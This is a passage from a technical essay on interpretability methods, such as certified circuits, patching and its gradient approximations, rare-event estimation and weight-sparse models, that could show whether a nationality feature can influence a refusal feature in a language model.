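Better understanding did help, as the guarantees from proofs of a given kind tended to be stronger for models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. By this standard, a feature graph would be a good explanation if someone could use it to prove a tight bound with little computation. The models Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers or normalisation, whereas a proof about A and B would have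 to handle both.

### Circuits with certificates

The closest existing work to a certified missing edge is *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026). They look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components that reproduces the whole network's output to within a set tolerance. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead give the network and the circuit the same input and use a verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay within the tolerance throughout a region. The developer could test A's influence the same way, using two copies of one model that differ only in A's setting.

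Their networks are small image models. Each region consists of all the images that differ from one of three chosen images by no more than a small amount at every pixel. They applied the verifier both to circuits found by sampling and to circuits built with the verifier's help:

| Images | Components in the network | Largest change per pixel | Sampled circuits that passed | Time to find a certified circuit |
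|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second, but most of the sampled circuits left out something that mattered. This happened even though they had matched the network on the images used to find them and the verifier allowed only tiny changes to those images. The certified circuits all passed the verifier's check, by construction, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones.

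These tests fixed the components outside the circuit at zero. A second guarantee is closer to a claim about missing influence. It requires the circuit's output to stay within the tolerance for every combination of values that the excluded components reach for some input in the region. All certified circuits passed again, compared with 33% to 63% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues had found by fixing the excluded components at zero or at their average values.

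Certified circuits also get larger as the set of inputs grows. For the digit network, a certified circuit needed about 15 of the 31 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.005, and 16 when it could change by 0.01. At 0.05 it needed 29, so the method could prove only two neurons unnecessary. None of the sampled circuits passed at 0.05. If language models behave similarly, a proof that A has no influence might succeed for small variations on one prompt but fail for the set of all requests that mention a nationality.

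The side-by-side method could in principle also provide the missing limit on reconstruction error, by comparing an MLP layer with its transcoder. But the step from 72 filters to 24,576 features in a single layer is very large, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Existing methods that provide guarantees for large language models certify a filter wrapped around the model, give statistical assurances about a distribution of prompts, or enforce explicit rules while the model runs (*Vertex-Softmax*, 2026). None of them covers the worst case of the model's own computation.

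Some error bounds for large models are also weaker than they appear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) study a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation on a given prompt. They derive a limit on the error that remains after correcting the estimate for curvature. This limit covers one replacement on one prompt, and it contains a constant that they could only estimate, by probing the model at three points. With the estimated constant, the limit held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% of those in Gemma 2 2B, so it is useful for flagging unreliable estimates but is not a worst-case bound, which would have to hold in every case.

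## What testing and sampling can establish

We can't yet produce proofs of this kind for large language models, so the developer will have to rely mainly on tests. The fifth premise was that what holds on tested inputs holds on all inputs. No finite set of tests can establish that unless it covers every case, as the 10,000 prompts did for two-digit addition. But tests can support the weaker claim that A seldom influences B on inputs like those tested, and we can use statistics to quantify how rare that influence is.

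### Large weights that never came into play

The simplest evidence is a count of how often two features are active together. The count mentioned earlier covered 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

A weight like this probably never affects the later feature, which would make it an interference weight. Ameisen and colleagues call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because their sample may have missed the few tokens on which the weight matters. A strongly negative weight may also be why two features are never active together, which is the problem TWERA has with suppression. The tokens also came from the transcoder's training data, which for this model was pretraining text and differs a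 good deal from the requests people send to an assistant.

### The rule of three

Suppose two features are active together with probability p at each token, independently of other tokens. The chance of seeing this nowhere in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in 150 million tokens, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on their rate at 2 in 100 million per token. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no events.

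That limit still allows some 20,000 events in a trillion tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models in general: people use them so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. If the 150 million tokens come from texts of 1,000 tokens each, and two features tend to be active together either throughout a text or not at all, the sample amounts to only 150,000 trials. The limit is then 2 in 100,000 texts.

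The developer must also choose the pair before looking at the counts. The 1,000 features have more than 9 billion connections to features in other layers. Among a million pairs whose true rate is exactly 2 in 100 million, about 50,000 would show no events by chance. To be 95% confident about all the unused pairs at once, the developer needs a limit of about 26/n, or 17 in 100 million.

A rate per token can also hide how often the event happens to the people it affects. If A is active on one token in 10,000, the sample contains only 15,000 tokens on which A could have had an effect. For those tokens, the limit is 3/15,000, or 2 in 10,000.

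None of these limits covers inputs chosen by an adversary, because an adversary does not pick messages at random. If each token in a ten-token phrase had a 1 in 50 chance of coming next, the phrase has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷. No realistic sample will contain it, but a user can type it in a few seconds. A larger sample hardly helps, while a proof for all inputs would cover the phrase.

### Activation patching

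Counting coactivations also misses some influence, because A can affect B from a different token or by keeping B off. The rule of three works for any yes-or-no event, so the developer can instead count how often changing A switches B on or off.

The standard way to make that change is activation patching. The developer runs the model on two prompts, such as the same request from a Brazilian user and from a Norwegian one. They then run the first prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the second prompt and let everything later respond. For a component n,

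effect of n = L(first prompt, with n at its value from the second) − L(first prompt)

Here L is any number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as B's pre-activation or the log-probability of a refusal.

The later parts of the original model all respond, so the effect includes small weights, chains of features, thresholds, attention, normalisation and whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Suppose the developer patches A on 30,000 independently chosen requests and B never switches. They can then be 95% confident that this patch would switch B on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of that kind, and they don't need any of the first four premises. (To test the concept and not just one feature, they would have to patch all the nationality features together.)

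Patching can also show that a layer's direct contribution is a poor guide to its effect. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two measures in two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Across about 695 pairs of answers per model, the average rank correlation between a layer's direct contribution to the score and its effect under patching was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. A small direct contribution therefore did not indicate a small effect. Nadaf suspects that redundant pathways compensate for the patched layer. Some of the mismatch probably arises because the patches changed a layer's output at every token, whereas the direct contribution counts only the last token.

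This kind of testing takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run for every pair of prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The method is therefore practical for testing one chosen feature but not for finding every component that might influence B.

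### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each component by the gradient, which is the rate at which L responds to a tiny change in that component:

estimated effect of n = (value on second prompt − value on first prompt) · gradient

Computing the estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training. The estimate is exact if L responds at a constant rate throughout the change. Kramár and colleagues identified two common situations in which the rate varies and the estimate can be close to zero even though the true effect is large.

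One is saturation, where the component feeds into a function that is flat at its present value. In the running example with C at 1.4, B's pre-activation without A is 0.316, below the threshold of 0.5, so B is off. A tiny increase in A leaves B off, so the gradient of B's activation and the estimate are both zero. Patching A to 5 raises the pre-activation to 0.616, and B's activation goes from 0 to 0.616. In the experiments, many of the missed effects involved attention. A head that already gives one token nearly all its attention barely reacts to a small change in its scores, but a large change can shift its attention to other tokens.

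The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues reduce both problems. To reduce saturation errors, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes afterwards. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the gradient calculation once per layer, each time ignoring everything that passes through that layer, and average the sizes of the results. If two opposing paths run through different layers, some of these calculations include only one of them.

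The changes were tested on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One prompt gave the city as Barcelona and left the model to name the country, and the patches came from the same prompt with Beijing as the city. The second change greatly improved the estimates for three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of these had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so if its effects cancelled, they did so in some other way.

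In practice, researchers use the estimates to rank components, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects. This catches effects that were overestimated but not those that were underestimated, which would make a claim of absence wrong.

### Patching random subsets

To put a limit on what the ranking may have missed, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top components and test the rest in groups. They patch random subsets, including each component with a small probability such as 3%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it (m₊) with the average effect of those that don't (m₋). If effects add up, m₊ − m₋ is the component's own effect.

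They then test the hypothesis that this effect is at least some size θ:

t = (θ − |m₊ − m₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

Each s is the standard deviation of one of the two groups, and each n is the number of subsets in that group. A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. The limit for the remaining components is the smallest θ that passes this test for all of them.

A developer who wants to claim that an effect is absent needs a test that starts by assuming the effect exists, so that too little data leaves that assumption in place. Most statistical tests start by assuming there is no effect, so too little data leads to a result of "no effect found".

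Suppose the developer patches 10,000 subsets, of which 300 contain A. The standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups, and the averages differ by 0.01. The denominator of the fraction is then about 0.0117. At 95% confidence, t must be at least 1.65, so θ is 0.01 + 1.65 × 0.0117, or about 0.03. The developer can rule out an average effect of A larger than 0.03. Halving the 1.65 × 0.0117 term would take four times as many subsets.

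In one published example, which used a single pair of prompts, the method found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which used many pairs and had no large missed effect, the limit on missed effects kept falling as the researchers added samples. The second test took much less computation per pair of prompts than patching the top 1,024 components one by one.

The limit holds only if effects add up, and thresholds often prevent that. Kramár and colleagues prove that if pairs of components interact, the estimate for each component differs from its effect alone by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions. When that probability is low, the estimate leaves out most of an interaction. Suppose A has no effect alone but an effect of 1 when another feature changes with it. If the inclusion probability is 3%, only 3% of the subsets containing A also contain the other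 feature, so A's estimated effect is 0.03.

The test can completely miss the influence of larger groups. In the earlier example, 200 features each added 0.01 to B, and B turned off only when at least 50 of them were off. A random 3% of the 200 is about six features, so almost no sampled subset would turn B off. The test would correctly show that each feature has little effect, but not that together they keep B on.

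The limit also applies to an average over prompts. If A has an effect of 1 on one prompt in a thousand and none on the others, its average effect is 0.001. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that mattered only for a particular name. They also found that positive and negative effects on different prompts frequently cancel, which can also make the average small.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

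Later work examined the errors of gradient estimates more generally. Zhang and Wang write the true effect of a patch as

true effect = gradient estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The middle term measures curvature along the direction of the patch. One additional backward pass is enough to compute it.

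Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the network after the component, rather than from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole path to the output differed from the local curvature by factors of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them. So the developer can't tell from A alone whether the estimate for A is reliable.

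These errors can remove an important component from a circuit. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect on a name-completion task, but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too low. Anyone keeping the top 20 heads by that estimate would have dropped it. The correction moved it to 12th.

Comparing the curvature term with the original estimate can also help identify unreliable estimates. With the recommended setting on Pythia-410M, this comparison flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. The correction can increase the error if the patch is large. On the name-completion task in the same model, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

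The estimated limit on the remainder was too low in a minority of cases, but it was usually well above the actual remainder, typically 3.4 times as large in GPT-2 and 7.6 times as large in Gemma 2 2B. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest. They occurred partly because the researchers measured the curvature's rate of change in only one direction, which can make the constant in the limit too small.

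Features cause a more basic problem because the derivation assumes that curvature changes gradually as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. This is true of the smooth functions in many language models, but ReLU has a corner at its threshold and JumpReLU has a jump. In the example with C at 1.4, both the gradient and the curvature of B's activation are zero at the starting point, so the corrected estimate is still zero, while the true effect is 0.616.

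The developer can avoid part of this problem by estimating the change in B's pre-activation and applying the threshold afterwards. In the example, the gradient estimate of the change is 0.30, which brings the pre-activation to 0.616, so B turns on. Kramár and colleagues suggest a similar step for connections between neurons. This step doesn't help with thresholds on intermediate features in a replacement model, but an original model with smooth activation functions has no such thresholds on the way to B.

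Zhang and Wang tested their method on about 2,500 JumpReLU autoencoder features in each of two layers of GPT-2. The gradient estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects, and the correction removed more than 80% of the remaining error. These results are encouraging for estimating how a feature affects the model's output. But they don't test whether one feature can switch on another, because Zhang and Wang leave the encoder's nonlinearity to future work.

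### Events too rare to sample

Showing that A switches B on fewer than one request in a billion would take three billion requests without a single switch, according to the rule of three. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs. They specified a distribution of inputs exactly, chose a target token, and estimated how often a small transformer would rank that token first.

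One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the difference. If D is the original distribution and Q is the second one,

estimated probability = average over draws x from Q of (1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0) × D(x)/Q(x)

Suppose the event occurs in a tenth of the draws from Q, always on inputs that are 100 million times as likely under Q as under D. The estimated probability of the event under D is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion, and a thousand draws from Q would contain about a hundred events.

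The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. It uses how close the model came to the event, which the rule of three ignores. In the running example, A adds 0.30 to B, so it turns B on only if the rest of B's pre-activation is between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose the rest averages −1 over 10,000 requests, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If it follows a normal curve, it will fall in that range on about 8 requests in 10 million. The developer could claim only a rate below 3 in 10,000 from the absence of events alone.

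But the smaller estimate depends on the shape of a curve where there are no data. If one request in 100,000 is about hunting knives and puts B in that range, the true rate is more than ten times the estimate, and the 10,000 requests probably include no such requests.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains a weakness of one of their extrapolation methods. The method splits each activation vector into a part that points towards the target and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million combinations. The estimates are biased if the two parts depend on each other. In the developer's case, the parts would depend on each other if people who mention a certain country also tend to ask about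 certain topics.

Importance sampling will usually give too low an estimate if the search behind Q overlooks one kind of input, and the developer could not tell from the result whether the influence is truly rare. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence that the influence is absent than an upper limit from the rule of three, even though the estimate is much smaller.

Newer methods use the model's internal activity to guide the search. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has the model write many texts at once and periodically shifts computation to the unfinished texts that seem most likely to lead to the event. In the paper's tests on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. A developer could try guiding the search with B's margin, which shows how close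 B is to turning on.

Models also pick their words partly by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, even without a jailbreak, models gave a harmful answer to many more of 313 harmful requests when sampled repeatedly. A developer who checks one reply per request could likewise miss a refusal that occurs once in a thousand replies.

Like ordinary test results, all these probabilities depend on the choice of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

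The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents estimating low probabilities as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deception by AI systems. Showing that a behaviour's probability is small enough can prove that no prompt causes it. If all six billion billion possible four-token prompts are equally likely, the developer would need to show that the probability is below one in six billion billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covers probabilities down to one in a billion, at which about six billion of those prompts could still cause the behaviour.

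## Models trained so that most connections are exactly zero

Proofs about small weights give bounds that are too loose, and tests cover only the inputs tried. Both problems would shrink if the connections missing from the graph were also missing from the computation. Some researchers therefore train models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that a graph can include an edge for every nonzero weight.

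### What an exact zero rules out

If a replacement model computes each feature from its nonzero weights only, and no path of such weights leads from feature A to feature B, then changing A while the input stays fixed can't change B. The change can affect only the features that A feeds, directly or through other features. Every other feature, including B, receives the same inputs as before, so its activation stays the same whatever its threshold.

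This argument doesn't depend on how active A becomes, how wide any margin is or which inputs the developer has tried. If every path includes a connection that is zero, the absolute path sum is zero, compared with 13 in the example with 400 intermediate features. The developer then needs separate support for only one of the five premises, that the graph contains every route.

The argument holds for ReLU and JumpReLU but not for TopK, where A can push another feature out of the top k even if no path of nonzero weights connects A to it.

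### Near zero is not zero

A penalty on the strength of connections makes them smaller but does not remove them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. They penalised the entries of the Jacobian between the two sets of features, which left far fewer large entries and only slightly reduced reconstruction quality. But nothing in the method sets an entry between two active features to exactly zero, so anyone drawing a graph from it must again choose a cut-off.

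A Jacobian also describes only small changes. To test larger ones, Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature's activation by 1, where the median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. With 32 features active on each side, each token has 1,024 active pairs, so the remaining 2.3% would be about 24 pairs per token. Many of the nonlinear connections had the shape of a JumpReLU, so a larger change in the input can have a large effect even where the slope is zero.

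The method's features belong to a stand-in attached to an existing model, although the MLP layer between them is the original. The method covers one layer at a time. The Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in the same models with random weights. This is the most encouraging result for the developer, because it suggests that models learn some of this sparsity themselves.

### A transcoder with a learned mask

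Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, gets exact zeros by giving every virtual weight an on-off switch. The stand-in imitates Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and a 512-dimensional stream. Each layer gets a cross-layer transcoder for its MLP and a sparse autoencoder for its attention output. Each of these dictionaries has 4,096 features, of which 16 can be active at a token. Training works as follows:

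1. Compute the virtual weight V_AB from each feature to each later one. Where the path runs through attention, the calculation includes the heads' fixed matrices and takes the attention patterns from the original model.
2. Give each virtual weight a learned score, and set its switch M_AB to 1 if the score is positive and to 0 otherwise. The table of switches is called the mask.
3. Run the dictionaries in two ways. In the ordinary pass, they read the original model's activity. In the sparse pass, each feature receives only what its connected predecessors send.
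4. Adjust the dictionaries and the scores to reduce a weighted sum of four losses.

Leaving out biases, and with σ for the activation function, the sparse pass computes

z_B = σ(the sum of M_AB × V_AB × z_A over all earlier features A)

A switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the score almost never flips it. Training therefore uses the switch to compute activations but replaces it with a smooth curve when calculating gradients. The four losses are:

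- the reconstruction error of the ordinary pass;
- the reconstruction error of the sparse pass;
- a faithfulness loss, which keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one;
- a penalty on switches that are on.

Training includes the ordinary pass partly because, early on, mistakes in the first layers of the sparse pass would corrupt everything after them. The ordinary pass also discourages the sparse pass from learning to reproduce the model's activity by a completely different mechanism, because the dictionaries in the ordinary pass read the original activity directly.

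Drori trained on 200 million tokens and varied the penalty on switches to get different numbers of connections. Reconstruction improved as features kept more connections, but the error stayed high. The dictionaries were poor even when trained in the standard way, and errors in the sparse pass built up from layer to layer even with every switch on.

In the run Drori examined most closely, the median feature had about 100 connections. Many features were dead, meaning they never activated on about a million test tokens. If fewer than 12.5% of a dictionary's features survive, it has fewer live features than the stream has dimensions, which defeats its purpose. A similar number of features died in standard dictionaries, so the masks are probably not the main cause, but the sparse pass lost more features than the ordinary pass.

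Many of the surviving connections made sense. A feature for news about companies or countries had connections from features for country names, news outlets and words such as "business". Another, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts, an example of feature splitting. Drori describes the work as early and the results as too ambiguous to conclude much from about the approach. Drori expects obvious gains in interpretability only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.

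Masks also take a lot of memory. A pair of dictionaries with 4,096 features each needs 17 million switches, and a pair with 24,576 features each would need 604 million. Drori suggests first using co-occurrence to choose about 1,000 candidate connections per feature. But co-occurrence misses effective suppression, so this shortcut could set the strongest suppressing weights to exactly zero in the stand-in, even though the original model still has that suppression.

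Strict sparsity could cause the same problem. In the one-layer model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 8 million virtual weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, though the model has only 2.9 million parameters. If larger models are similar, a replacement model with few connections must leave out influences that the original model uses.

### What the mask does not cover

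Even within Drori's stand-in, several routes bypass the switches:

- The original model supplies the attention patterns and normalisation factors, so A can affect B through either without an edge.
- Every feature reads the token embeddings directly, through unmasked weights. Changing A by hand does not change the embeddings, so this route carries no influence from A. But it can carry nationality, because the word "Brazilian" can contribute to B without activating A.
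- The sparse pass drops the reconstruction errors, so it can't show influence that the dictionaries fail to capture.
- The dictionaries use TopK, so features compete for the 16 places.

A missing path in this system therefore supports only the claim that A cannot influence B in the stand-in when attention, normalisation and the selection of active features are held fixed.

### Why 100 connections per feature is too many

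The developer also needs the path to be missing. If every feature has 100 incoming connections, B has 100 direct inputs, and those have up to 10,000 inputs of their own. Two steps back from B can therefore reach every feature in a dictionary of 4,096.

The true numbers are smaller because paths overlap. Suppose each layer has N features, and each feature reads from 100 features chosen at random from the layer before. If B depends on r features in one layer, the share of the previous layer that it does not depend on is

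(1 − 100/N)^r

Starting from B and applying this repeatedly gives the share of each earlier layer that has a path to B:

| Features per layer | 1 layer back | 2 layers back | 3 layers back | 4 layers back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 24,576 | 0.4% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 100% |

Reducing the number of connections only delays the spread of indirect influence. With 20 connections per feature and 4,096 features per layer, feature B depends on every feature four layers back. Even with two connections per feature, B would depend on about 80% of the features in a layer far enough back.

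A path from A to B doesn't guarantee influence, since the features along it may never respond to A. But if a path exists, the developer can't rule out influence from the graph alone and still needs bounds and tests. Sparse connections make the bounds tighter. In the example with 400 intermediate features, suppose a mask keeps A's direct weight of 0.01 to B but only nine of the intermediate features, each with weights of 0.04 from A and to B. Since A never exceeds 20, the bound with ReLU falls from 13 to 20 × (0.01 + 9 × 0.04 × 0.04) = 0.488, just below B's margin of 0.5. The same connections are missing on every input, whereas the number of active features in an ordinary transcoder can vary between inputs.

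A has no path to B only when whole regions of the graph are disconnected. Suppose we divide each of the earlier layers of 4,096 features into 16 blocks of 256, keeping 100 connections per feature but allowing them only within a block. The graph has exactly as many edges as before, but B can now depend on at most 256 features in any layer, and A can't reach B if it is in another block. A single nonzero weight from A's block to B's, however, could create paths between most of their features.

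Drori's penalty depends on how many switches are on, not where they are, so it gives training no particular reason to produce separate blocks. The developer could forbid every path from nationality features to B. In a stand-in, this would prove nothing, because if the original model has such a path, the stand-in would just imitate it less well. In the model that users talk to, it would be a real restriction, but nationality could still influence B through features nobody has labelled as nationality, such as those for city names or dialect spellings.

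### Zeros in the model itself

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, and they kept fewer entries as training progressed. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The zeros hold for every input and are part of the model itself, so reconstruction error is not a concern.

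The models, trained at OpenAI on Python code, have up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One model uses nine edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The four components in that circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly trace them all.

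Gao and colleagues also used the weights to predict how a model would fail on unfamiliar inputs. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. They expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did.

But that circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, or about 47 each. If half of those edges are incoming and other units have about as many, tracing back three steps could reach about 13,000 units, more than the 2,048 channels in the stream of most of these models. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of edges in a task's circuit, and a model can do well on that measure even if almost every unit has a path to every other.

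In these models, influence can also bypass the sparse weights. The models normalise the stream, which lets every channel slightly affect all the others. They also use a version of TopK that keeps only the activations with the largest absolute values, so units compete to stay active. A dense table adds a contribution from the latest token directly to the output, although this can't affect units inside the model. A strict proof that A has no influence on B would need a design without normalisation or competition.

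The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and handle scattered nonzero weights far more slowly. For a model of a given size, more zeros mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as challenging.

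They expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They propose training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour such as refusal, which is what the developer needs. The zero connections would then again belong to a stand-in, not to the model being explained.

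### Larger models

Later work reaches larger models by giving up part of the guarantee. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. The researchers did this for single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. With all 48 replaced, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they retrained the nonzero values. A model trained to be sparse from the start had a loss of 3.45 with about the same number of nonzero weights, but took more than 100 times as many tokens to train.

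The zeros in the two factors are exact, but the product of the factors only approximates the original matrix. The zeros are therefore not facts about the model in use unless the developer deploys the factored version. That version also keeps about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices have. At that density, nearly everything will have a path to everything else unless the zeros fall into separate blocks.

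Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead retrain existing models so that attention connects few tokens. In a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the possible connections between tokens stayed active, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Nothing passes through a connection that is off, and these zeros are part of the retrained model itself. But each connection has a gate that depends on the two tokens' streams, so a connection that is off in one prompt may be on in another. A can also influence the gates. The retraining makes the attention routes on a given prompt much easier to trace, but it doesn't remove any route for all inputs.

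In a model of any size, the developer has to know which units represent nationality and which make the model more likely to decline. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe when individual MLP weights matter and then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions were reliable for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

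### When pruning removes a real connection

Even in a sparse model, a connection missing from a small circuit can still have influence, because the search for small circuits removes connections that are not zero. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work of Gao and colleagues with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits than a dense one, but some of these circuits worked differently from the models they came from.

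One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people differ in gender, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences where both people have the same gender, so it must have used the first person's name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original sentences, but many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, apparently because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender.

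Someone who read such a circuit would conclude that the first name never drives the choice of pronoun, although the full model relies on it. A developer could similarly miss the influence of nationality on refusals by searching for a refusal circuit with prompts in which nationality and topic always go together.

Drori found other mismatches. Some units responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model, and one circuit spread its attention evenly where the model focused on the name. About 30 units were even enough for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

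Normalisation explains part of this. Removing most units shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation step amplifies the few that remain. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger but did not reliably behave like the full model on same-gender sentences.

Drori blames the search method and says the results are weak evidence against weight-sparse training itself. The search also set removed units to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their average values instead, and Drori thinks doing that might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits are not fully faithful by stricter standards.

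In a discussion of Drori's results, one researcher proposed letting an adversary choose which of the excluded units to remove to make the circuit fail. A circuit that passes this test can't depend on removing a convenient combination of units whose effects cancel. A developer can avoid the adversarial search by using the full table of nonzero weights, where a missing connection has a weight of exactly zero, but would then have to account for all the paths that pruning had removed.
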